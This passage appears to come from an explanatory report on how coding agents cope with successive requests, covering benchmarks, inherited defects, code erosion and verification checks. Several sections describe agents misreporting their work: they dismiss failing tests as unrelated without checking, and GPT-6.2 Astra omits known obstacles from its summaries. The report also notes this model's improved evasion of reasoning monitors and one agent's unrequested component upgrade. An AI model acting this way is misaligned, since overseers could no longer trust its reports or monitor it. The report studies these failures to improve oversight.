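Cognition sells Devin, trains its own models and ranks them on FrontierCode alongside models from its competitors, some of which it depends on. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Silas Alberti's team at Cognition trains and tests the models behind Devin and has tried nearly every generation of Claude. Alberti also helped build FrontierCode. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition applies its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training its models. Even without cheating, a model could have an advantage if the people who trained it share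 the benchmark's idea of good code.

The published results show little sign that FrontierCode favours Cognition's own models. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, another company's model. According to Cognition, that training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and between 4.5 and 5.8 points on three benchmarks that Cognition didn't make. The gain on FrontierCode 2.0 was 6.2 points. SWE-2 also fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared on both versions, which would be surprising if Cognition had designed the benchmark to favour its own product. The evidence from SWE-1.7 is less clear. It beat its base model by 12.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 8.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-Bench Multilingual, but the base model already scored over 70% on the latter two, which left less room to improve.

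Cognition's comparison with SWE-Bench Pro is harder to assess because Cognition describes it in two ways in the launch post. The first description is that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. The second is that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", which also counts false negatives. If both refer to the same solutions and the same comparison benchmark, they can both be true only if false negatives also fell by 81%. Cognition may have meant the second, since a chart in the post covers both kinds of error. In either case, Cognition decided which solutions had been misclassified, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without the tasks.

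Lu and colleagues keep their tasks private to avoid contamination, which had helped make SWE-bench Verified unusable, and they offer to evaluate any developer's model. Outsiders therefore can't check the tasks for unfair criteria, as OpenAI and others did with the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI instead published its tasks, harness and grading instructions. To look for memorized answers, its researchers compared successful refactorings with the reference solutions. The overlap in added lines averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is well short of wholesale copying, but the tasks are now public, so later models may have seen them in training.

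## What happens when the next request builds on the agent's own code?

A maintainer who makes a design rule blocking is predicting that breaking it will cause trouble later. The next request tests that prediction. Suppose the operator of the comment site is happy with the CSV export and now wants the same comments as JSON, another text format for data. If the agent kept the code that selects comments separate from the code that writes CSV, it only has to add a second writing function. If it mixed the two in one long loop, it has to untangle the loop or copy it, including the permission rule. The mixed design caused no trouble before this request because it produced the same CSV file as the separated one.

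Errors in earlier code can also make the next change wrong. If the selection code leaves out replies by mistake, a JSON export that reuses it will leave them out too, even if the code is tidy. Benchmarks measure these inherited errors much better than they measure poor structure.

### Ten agents and 73 growing features

Wang and colleagues built FeatureArc from the histories of 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. They used a pipeline of language models to look for features that developers had extended several times, and to turn each extension into a stage with a specification and hidden tests. After sampling, screening and checking by hand, they kept 73 features with 2 to 10 stages each.

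One of these features begins with a function called `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The next stage adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. A third stage lets runs accept files. A mistake in `app.run()` can therefore cause failures in the later stages. Across all the features, an average of 54% of the files that developers changed in a later stage were files they had already changed for the same feature.

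The agent keeps its code and its conversation from stage to stage and has up to four hours for each. When it stops, the hidden tests run, but it never receives the results, and nobody rolls back failed work. This setup is level L4 of the delegation scale. After the last stage, a separate set of tests checks the whole feature.

| Agent's model | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Next stage passed, if all earlier ones had |
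|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 76.1% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% | 72.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 24.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% | 66.2% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 21.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 19.2% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 61.5% |
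| All ten | 62.7% | 28.5% | 70.1% |

Tencent, where most of the researchers work, makes Hunyuan 4 Preview, so its third place deserves a little caution.

Most of the drop from 62.7% to 28.5% is expected because an agent must pass several stages in a row. The average feature has 3.6 stages. If an agent passes the first stage 62.7% of the time and each later stage 70.1% of the time, its chance of passing them all is 0.627 × 0.701²·⁶, or about 25%. Agents completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

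More surprisingly, the last column of the table suggests that extending its own code is no harder for an agent than writing the first version, as long as everything has worked so far. The comparison makes later stages look somewhat easier than they are, because easy features and strong agents are more likely to get that far. But success also didn't decline from the second stage to the third and beyond, so the number of stages alone doesn't seem to make agents fail more often.

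### How one error spreads

Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after passing a stage, but in 22.6% after failing one. Part of that gap could arise because a feature with a hard first stage probably has a hard second one too. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, and the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. The gap also appeared for every agent, so weak agents failing repeatedly can't fully explain it.

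Three language models read the session records to trace the cause of each failure. They attributed 47.1% of all failures in later stages fully to inherited defects and another 25.9% partly to them, for a total of 72.9% after rounding. The first author judged 90 of these cases without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on all 90.

Other explanations account for much less. Agents seldom broke the project's existing behaviour. When the final code had all the new behaviour, it failed the tests of existing behaviour only 3.3% of the time. Long sessions, in which the harness has to compress the conversation, lowered success by only about 5 or 6 points.

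The errors survive mainly because agents don't notice them. In 94.9% of cases after a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where it did notice, so detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair. Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a working feature.

In 73.8% of stages, the last test the agents ran passed. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with a passing final test passed the hidden tests.

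One reason is that the agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages. Another is that an agent tests its own reading of the specification. Even when an agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion, its code passed the hidden tests only 54.9% of the time. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 stages where the agent's thorough tests passed but the hidden tests failed, the first failed expectation was stated in a specification in 34 cases, followed from a specification in 12, and followed from the project's existing code in 14.

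Failing tests didn't help much either. Agents finished 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they said the failure was old or unrelated. They had checked this in only 23 of those 321 stages by running the same test on the stage's starting code.

Results are similar on larger tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps, each step an engineering job with a budget of two to four hours. The success rate was 70.2% after a passed step, coincidentally the same figure as above, and 14.1% after a failed one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at a whole task, and 12.5% where the steps were new features. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did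 the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) adds requirements that sometimes conflict with earlier ones. It found that success in single rounds can overstate how reliable an agent is over many rounds, and that the two measures can rank models differently.

### The same task from two starting points

FeatureArc shows that inherited functional errors matter, but it does not measure code structure. Some of its failed stages may have been harder because the agent had tangled its own code earlier. To test this, researchers need to give an agent the same task twice, once on its own code and once on someone else's.

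*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each second and third change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs of attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that passed both the new tests and all earlier ones.

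| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly because an agent that solves the new task but leaves an old failure in place doesn't count as a success. But even on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when they started from their own faulty code. In one project, an agent's code split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic for the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

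The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.9 points worse to 5.5 points better. Extra lines, different files and other signs of poor structure didn't predict when an agent's own code would hinder it.

This is good evidence that unnoticed errors do more damage than untidy code, at least over a short period. But the typical change was 17 lines long, and an agent had made at most two earlier changes to the code it inherited, so poor structure may not have had time to cause problems.

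One case suggests how that could start. The task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer defined the renamed parts of the language once for the whole module, while Claude Code with a DeepSeek model changed only the places that the task used. The agent later solved the next task when it started from the developer's version, but failed when it started from its own. Each setting ran only once, so chance may have played a part.

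### Does the structure get worse?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured code structure directly over longer sequences of requests. Agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, with 196 requests in total. One program, a tool for searching source code, first handles only Python. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns and automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes every function for Python alone will have to rework much of the program at the second request. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the structure itself. Each request starts a new session, and only the existing code carries over from earlier ones.

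The researchers use two measures. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every `if` and every loop:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

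Suppose the comment export has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 80 together. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 160/240, or 67%. Only functions with a complexity above 10 count towards the numerator. This cut-off is rather arbitrary, but other cut-offs hardly changed how well erosion predicted later results.

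Erosion rose in 77% of the sequences and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 per program. In a resource-management tool, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight requests. By the end, seven command-line options each had their own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never wrote a shared function for them.

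Code duplication nearly doubled over the course of a problem, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, duplicates range from 4.7% of lines (GPT 5.5) to 14.6% (one configuration of MiniMax M2.7). Neither the paper nor the leaderboard covers models from late 2026.

People's code also gets worse with age, but apparently less. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects, and it rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is loose because the agents had to add a large feature at every step, while the researchers sampled the human projects at up to 30 commits (recorded changes), which could be small or years apart. The agents' basic instructions also mentioned only correctness, not code quality.

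When the instructions did ask for clean code, the programs started out much better. Average erosion for GPT 5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still deteriorated with each request. GPT 5.5 also solved fewer requests, 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

No model did better than that 14.8%, and none completed a whole program. The data don't support blaming the decaying structure. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with success on the next request (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of that request (0.17). The program's size predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50), but that may only be because programs are largest at the end of a sequence, when an agent has the most requirements to keep satisfying.

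### What feedback changes

The benchmarks above leave the agent alone with its mistakes, whereas real users often step in, as they did in the SWE-chat sessions.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such help. An agent builds a web server that stores data. The agent then receives up to 100 further requests, each combining several changes, such as renaming a field or adding a calculation. The test ends at the first failure that the agent doesn't repair. The researchers tested only open models, none of which is now among the best.

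Without feedback, no combination of model and harness lasted more than 6.2 requests on average, even though the instructions contained everything needed to pass. A common error was accepting an empty value in a field where the instructions forbade it. The table shows how far GLM-5 got in the OpenCode harness when it received feedback and could retry up to twice after each failure.

| What the agent learns after a failure | Average requests completed |
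|---|---|
| Nothing, and the test ends | 4.5 |
| Only that something failed | 10.7 |
| Which check failed and how | 57.0 |

Pointing out the failing behaviour (L2 in FeatureArc's terms) helped far more than saying only that the work had failed (L3). Programs grew to about 6,000 lines, but Sobal and colleagues recorded only their size, so the results don't show whether the code's structure also got worse.

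Few users could give feedback this good, because the hidden tests checked every field and rule after each request. The operator of the comment site would quickly notice an export that doesn't open, and would probably mention it before asking for JSON, but an export that leaks comments under legal hold looks normal. So FeatureArc's 28.5% is too pessimistic when faults are easy to see and the user looks at each version, though it may be about right for faults that users can't see.

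### Could the agent simply rewrite the code?

Developers care about design because badly structured code takes people a long time to change. If an agent can replace a whole feature in an hour, bad structure can never delay a change by more than that hour. The operator could keep the specification and the tests, and treat the code as disposable.

Several of these results support this view. Running GPT 5.5 through all the requests for an average SlopCodeBench program cost about $8, and erosion barely predicted failure in that benchmark. In SWE-Maintain, agents extended their own code as successfully as the developers' code, provided their own had passed the earlier tests. Snorkel AI says that rewriting an entire codebase is often easier than extending what an agent wrote, though it means this as a criticism.

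But a rewrite is useful only if it is right, which includes preserving everything the old code did correctly. None of these benchmarks directly compares rewriting a feature with extending it. The closest evidence is the 13 tasks in Multi-step SWE where agents moved an old application through successive versions of its framework while keeping its behaviour the same. The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 19.2% of their attempts. A single rewrite should succeed more often than a chain of at least five migrations, so the success rate in the operator's case is probably higher.

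In one failure, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component that nobody had asked it to touch, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it. Smaller restructurings are risky too, and some failed behaviour tests in SWE Atlas.

Someone also has to decide that the code needs rewriting. Agents in SlopCodeBench were free to start over at any request, but the amount of code they changed fell from 97% of the program's size early in the sequence to 30% late in it. In Multi-step SWE, six of the nine models typically left more than an hour unused on the steps they failed. Agents might rewrite more if users told them to, but a user who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to ask, and an agent that misread the specification once may misread it again.

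Reviewing a rewrite takes longer as well. The median FeatureArc feature has 1,453 lines of source code by the end, more than three times the number changed in the median stage. A maintainer who wants to read what they merge would have to reread the whole feature after every rewrite, unless the tests are good enough to replace that reading.

Rewriting therefore makes the most sense for a self-contained piece of code with thorough tests, such as the part of the export that puts quotation marks around CSV fields. It doesn't help much with the copied permission rule, because an agent that rewrites `can_read` has no failing test to point it to the copy.

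## Which checks catch what the tests miss?

A copied permission rule can go unnoticed for years because ordinary tests keep passing when the two copies start to differ. Other checks can find it, and a project can run several of them between the agent's first draft and the feature's release to all users. The problems a check can find depend on what it compares the code with, which may be the agent's own reading of the request, a general rule, another program, a person's knowledge of the project or the experience of real users.

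### The agent's own tests

The earliest check is the tests that the agent writes while it works. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) finds that tests by three agents are far more comprehensive than human ones. Much of that advantage comes from the number of tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as people did, but each covered only 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test. The agents' advantage was smaller on bigger projects, and on large ones Codex's tests were only about as good as human ones.

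A test can run a line of code without checking what it does. Some of the agents' tests still passed after the researchers replaced the function under test with a stub. This was least common in Python and most common in Rust. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar weakness in SWE Atlas, where agents usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. For the comment export, such tests would check that a moderator's file includes hidden comments, but not that a visitor's file leaves them out.

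Agents also rely heavily on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). Suppose a test of the export replaces `can_read` with a mock that always returns true. The test will pass even if the export calls it with the user and the comment in the wrong order, which would crash the real function.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of more than 200,000 files, found that agents' assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expected value, were about as strong as people's. But the agents' tests were more likely to give different results on identical code, often because of careless file handling or uncontrolled random numbers. Developers who see these false failures every week may start to ignore real ones.

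Writing more tests seems unlikely to make an agent's code better. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage new test files on SWE-bench Verified (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*). This changed whether the agents wrote such files on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The test files contained more print statements than assertions, so agents seem to use them largely to see what the code is doing.

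These were mostly small fixes by models from 2025, in projects that already had tests. The FeatureArc results give little support to the idea that an agent's own tests matter more for a new feature that no other tests cover. Among stages that followed a passed stage, 71.3% of those ending with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 70.2% of all such stages. What the tests covered made more difference. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, those that had checked every acceptance criterion passed 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for those that had checked only some. Careful agents may also write better code, so the tests may not be the cause of this difference.

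Simple checks can catch some failures. In 18.1% of the FeatureArc stages that failed on new behaviour, the hidden tests didn't compile, mostly because of mismatched interfaces, such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. Three-quarters of the missing names were in a specification that the agent had received, and a short script could check the finished code for those names. Rerunning the tests from earlier requests is also worthwhile, because a quarter of the runs that passed the last stage's tests failed the test of the whole feature.

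Building the project on a clean machine is just as simple. In Mehta's experiment, a browser-testing tool hardly helped, because many of the applications failed before a browser could open them.

### What the agent reports at handover

Many users read the agent's closing summary before its code, and some read only the summary. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

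The obstacle on the comment site might be a test database that won't start. The agent skips the permission tests, finishes the export and reports that the export is ready, so the operator has no reason to check permissions.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarizing OpenAI's system card, describes these as known obstacles, which makes them easier to deal with than the errors that agents in FeatureArc never noticed. An agent can report a problem it knows about, so the operator can ask it to list every command that failed, every test it skipped and every requirement it couldn't check, but no instruction will make it report a mistake it has overlooked. The two tests don't show how often such omissions happen in ordinary coding, and on most other alignment tests the models performed much like their predecessor.

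The session record is better evidence than the agent's summary because it shows whether the agent checked its claims. Agents in FeatureArc usually dismissed a failing test as old or unrelated without checking. Three language models read the records to look for this, and their majority verdict matched a human reader's in 41 of 44 cases. A model doing this review should focus on the commands and their output, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

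### General rules tried on many inputs

An ordinary test contains one example and its expected result. In property-based testing, the developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries it on many generated ones. For the export, the rule could be that nobody receives a comment that `can_read` refuses them:

```python
@given(users(), lists(comments()))
def test_no_leaks(user, comments):
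    for c in export(user, comments):
        assert can_read(user, c)
```

Here `users()` and `comments()` generate random users and comments. The code from the agent that copied only part of the permission rule leaks a comment under legal hold in three of the 16 combinations of facts. If each fact is a coin toss, 20 random user-comment pairs have a 98% chance of including at least one of the three (1 − (13/16)²⁰). The developer who writes the rule doesn't have to remember legal holds, because `can_read` already covers them.

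The same test can catch a complete copy of the rule only once the copy and `can_read` differ. When the operator changes `can_read` to exclude suspended moderators, the copy no longer matches it and the test fails, provided the generator sometimes produces a suspended moderator.

Another useful property to test is that writing comments to CSV and reading them back returns the same comments. Generated comments with line breaks or quotation marks quickly expose code that writes them incorrectly. But if the agent also wrote the CSV reader, both may contain the same mistake, and the test will pass even though no spreadsheet can open the file.

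### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing `can_read(user, c)` with `True`, and runs the tests. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that fault. This could happen with the export if every test signs in as an administrator and exports only comments an administrator may read. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail.

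*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends planting faults in the code to check whether the tests catch them, particularly when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the result. Agents can also plant the faults, and the paper cites evidence that language models imitate real bugs better than traditional tools do.

A fault can survive even when the tests are good. Swapping the two halves of `user.is_moderator or not comment.hidden` changes the code but not the result, so no test can or should fail. Someone has to separate such cases from real gaps in the tests, which takes time.

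Mutation testing also can't show that a feature is missing code it needs, because it only alters code that exists. If an agent builds an export without a permission check and the tests never mention permissions, those tests could still get a perfect mutation score. SWE Atlas therefore combines a simple form of mutation with a rubric that lists the situations the tests should cover. Agents passed the mutation check about 10 to 15 points more often than the rubric.

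### Comparing two programs

If another program already does the job, a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose the operator has been exporting comments with a slow old script. Running the script and the new feature on last year's comments would reveal differences in how they handle dates, accents or deleted comments that nobody had thought to test. This works well for rewrites and translations, where the old version defines the right behaviour.

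Someone still has to interpret any difference, and Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't decide whether most of the differing patches they examined were correct. The old script may also have faults, which a faithful copy will reproduce. An entirely new feature has nothing to be compared with unless somebody writes a second, simpler version, and an agent that writes both versions may misread the request in the same way twice.

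### Scanning for security holes

A security scanner searches code for patterns that often cause vulnerabilities, such as a database query built from a visitor's input. With the right rule, it could have flagged the unsafe YAML loader that Kimi-K3's own checks missed.

Scanners still have many security flaws to find. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this agent scored 82.1% for function but only 34.1% for security on a set of realistic coding tasks. Both scores were about 14 points higher than with GPT-5.6 Sol (67.6% and 20.1%), so the gap barely changed. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security products, but the pattern agrees with the independent studies of secure code.

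A scanner has no information about a site's policies, so it would probably miss the leak of comments under legal hold for the same reason that agents do. Sending a comment to a browser is normal code, and nothing in it shows that the comment is evidence in a court case. A scanner may also warn about code that is safe in context, such as a query assembled from fixed text.

### Proving that the code meets its specification

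Tests sample the possible inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. The developer states in a mathematical language what the code must do, and a program checks each step of the argument that the code does it. The permission rule alone has only 16 combinations, so trying them all amounts to a proof. Comments can contain any text, so proving that the CSV writer always produces a readable file requires a general argument.

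The proof is only as good as the specification. Suppose it requires that every comment in the file is one the user may read, as the property above does. An export that always produces an empty file meets this specification perfectly. A better version also requires every comment that the user may read:

for every user u and comment c: c is in export(u) ⇔ can_read(u, c)

Even with a proof, the code can be wrong. If `can_read` lacks the rule about suspended moderators, the proof guarantees that the export always applies an outdated policy. And if the specification repeats the agent's misreading of the request, the agent can prove that its code meets the specification even though the code doesn't do what was requested.

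With a formal proof, a maintainer who trusts the proof checker can review one line of specification instead of the code behind it. But that line doesn't cover speed, code structure or how a spreadsheet will treat a comment that starts with "=". The proof also relies on assumptions about the database and the web framework. Formal proof therefore suits the CSV writer or the permission rule much better than the whole feature.

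### Agreeing on a plan before the code exists

A wrong specification is cheapest to correct before anybody has built on it. Suppose the agent first sends the operator this plan:

1. Add an export button to the moderation page.
2. In a new file, select the comments that the user may see.
3. Convert them to CSV and return the file immediately.

An operator who knows the project might ask why the second step needs its own selection when `can_read` exists, and might point out that the largest article has 200,000 comments. Before the agent writes the export, each correction takes one sentence, and tests can't help because there is nothing to run. Afterward, the same corrections mean changing the code, adapting the tests and reviewing everything again.

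However, a plan contains only what the agent has thought of. If it leaves out legal holds, the operator has to notice the gap. The agent may also drift from a good plan during a long session. Once the operator has corrected the plan, the result no longer counts as a first attempt in the sense used here, though most developers would accept the result.

CodeSpec, which Wang and colleagues at Beihang University introduced in July 2026, tries to prevent the drift by turning the plan into checks that a computer can run. It works in four steps:

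1. The model splits the request into smaller requirements.
2. For each requirement, it works out the functional chain and has to support every link with evidence from both the request and the existing code.
3. It turns each chain into two sets of checks. Architecture checks confirm that the planned parts exist, are connected as intended and pass on the right data. Behaviour checks cover outputs, unusual inputs and changes of state.
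4. The agent writes the code, runs both sets and makes repairs until everything passes or its budget runs out.

For the comment export, an architecture check could require that the selection calls `can_read` and that only its result reaches the CSV writer. The copied rule would fail that check even when it produced the right file.

The researchers tested CodeSpec on FeatureBench's 200 tasks and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in every harness. RTADev, the closest competitor, also plans the architecture first but writes the plan as ordinary text.

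| Harness | Average share of new-behaviour tests passed | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 18 | $0.11 |

CodeSpec did best, but it solved only three more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, which has no planning stage. A difference that small could easily be chance. CodeSpec cost about $1.14 per solved task, compared with $0.72 for mini-SWE-agent. The improvement in partial results is more convincing, because it also appeared on smaller sets of tasks and with another model, GPT-5.4-mini.

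On a set of 100 tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 24 and CodeSpec 17. The 24 may be a misprint, because the other four harnesses solved 56% to 61% as many tasks on this set as on the full 200, while mini-SWE-agent supposedly solved 96% as many.

The architecture checks and the behaviour checks both seem to contribute. On 30 tasks, CodeSpec passed an average of 70.7% of the tests. It passed 66.6% without the architecture checks, 64.0% without the behaviour checks, and 62.6% without either. Running the checks also seems to matter. On requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the full method passed 71.8% of the tests, while a version that kept the same plan as text passed 43.8%. The exact size of that gap is unreliable with so few tasks, but a task on MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, shows how it can arise. The text-based plans identified the main parts, but the agents then left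 out an import between two modules and didn't finish a conversion step.

CodeSpec still failed at least one hidden test on 172 of the 200 tasks. The same model writes the checks and the code, so if it misreads a requirement, both will be wrong. Such misreadings are less likely with FeatureBench's long, precise requests than with the operator's one-line request, so the gains may not carry over to everyday use.

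### Review by a second model

Another model can review the finished change against the request before any person does. This costs little and can find faults that no test covers, such as a copied rule or the same bug in a parallel function. The reviewing model works best when given the original request and the whole repository rather than the first agent's summary, which may repeat that agent's misunderstanding.

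How useful such a reviewer is depends on its false alarms as well as its detection rate. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 features right, and the reviewing model flags 80% of the faulty features and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 16 faulty features and 16 sound ones, so half of its warnings are false. Four of the 68 features it lets through are faulty, which is about 6%, compared with 20% before the review, but someone has to investigate the 32 warnings.

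Better rates are possible on narrow questions, which are easier than judging a whole feature. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models judged only whether tests were too strict, and the two rates were 89% and 4%. At those rates, about 85% of the warnings in the example would be right.

A reviewing model can also support its finding with a failing test. Many tools treat such a test as faulty and rewrite it until it passes, which can leave the test expecting the buggy behaviour. TestAgent, the system in *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), keeps a failing test if it attributes the failure to the code. Two of the researchers examined 167 of these tests from six projects and confirmed that 154, or 92%, revealed real bugs. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs the system missed.

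The choice of model matters too. Three models in the same study attributed 21%, 46% and 24% of failures to the code. Models don't all make the same mistakes, so a reviewer from a different model family may notice something the coding agent overlooked. Both can still miss the same problem, especially if it involves a policy that nobody has written down.

### Review by people

A person who knows the project can supply those policies. The operator may remember the court case, or know that the marketing team will open every export in a spreadsheet. People can also tell when a feature does something sensible that isn't what they wanted, and they often find this out faster by using it for five minutes than by reading the code.

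Agents' output takes a long time to read. The median stage in FeatureArc changes 426 lines of source code and 416 lines of tests in the developers' own version. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about two hours. If the agent has written several times as many tests as a person would, the reader either needs much longer or skips the tests and misses the vacuous ones.

A large change also draws the reviewer's attention to the lines the agent added, so a missing permission check is easy to overlook. The agent didn't touch the file that contains `can_read`, so a reviewer who has forgotten `can_read` will see only a short, reasonable selection rule. To find the copy, the reviewer has to ask where else the project makes this decision.

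Human reviewers miss serious faults even in human-written code, as the SusVibes vulnerabilities show. They also disagree with each other. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some human-written solutions that their own projects had once merged.

Splitting the work makes review easier. The operator could first ask for the code that selects the comments, then the CSV writer, then the button. The reviewer can compare 40 lines of selection code with `can_read` in a few minutes. Specific questions help too, such as who can download the file, what happens with 200,000 comments, and which existing function this code resembles. The reviewer should ask for the measurement behind any claim about speed and repeat it.

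### Release in stages

Some faults appear only with real data and real users. In a staged release, the operator switches the export on for a small group, watches what happens and then extends it to more people. A setting called a feature flag lets the operator switch the export off without changing the code.

Releasing a feature to a small group first protects most users but reveals fewer faults. Suppose the site's users make 200 exports a week, and one export in 100 fails because of an unusual character. If 5% of users have the feature, they make about 10 exports a week, and the chance that at least one fails in the first week is under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with 87% if everyone has it. The operator needs about 300 exports for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, which would take the small group 30 weeks. A trial of a few days therefore finds common faults but often misses rare ones.

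Monitoring catches only the problems it is set up to detect. Error counts and response times reveal crashes and slow queries, but an export that leaks comments under legal hold causes neither, and the visitor who receives the file may never complain. The operator could add an alarm for any such comment in a file sent to someone who isn't an administrator, but only if they had already thought of the leak.

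Before releasing the feature, the operator can also run it in the background on live data, check the selected comments against `can_read`, and discard the files. This tests the code on real comments without showing them to visitors.

Rollback returns the site to the old code. It doesn't bring back a file someone has already downloaded, and it may not undo changes to the database. If the new version has stored comments in a format the old version can't read, rolling back can break the site. The operator should try the rollback on a copy of the data before the release. Faults that can't be undone need to be checked for earlier.

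| Fault | Checks that can find it | What can still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The project doesn't build, or a promised function is missing | Clean build, comparison with the names in the specification | A test machine unlike the users' machines |
| A new request breaks earlier behaviour | Rerunning all earlier tests, comparison with the old version | Earlier tests that were already too weak |
| Wrong output for unusual data | Property-based tests, comparison with a reference, staged release | A generator that never produces such data, or too few real uses |
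| Tests that would pass on broken code | Mutation testing, review of the tests | Code that the agent never wrote |
| Misread request | Agreed plan, a person trying the feature | Tests, proofs and reviews that share the misreading |
| Known insecure pattern | Security scan, review by a second model | A pattern the scanner has no rule for |
| Breach of an unstated policy | Review by someone who knows the policy, a property or alarm based on it | Nobody involved remembers the policy |
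| Copied rule or logic in the wrong layer | Agreed plan, architecture checks, review of the surrounding code | A reviewer who reads only the changed lines |
| Unrequested changes | Limits on which files may change, review of the full change | A large change that the reviewer skims |
| Slow code | Tests with realistic amounts of data, monitoring during a staged release | Small test data or a small first group |
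| Obstacle missing from the agent's report | Session record, explicit questions, rerunning the checks | An agent that never noticed the problem |
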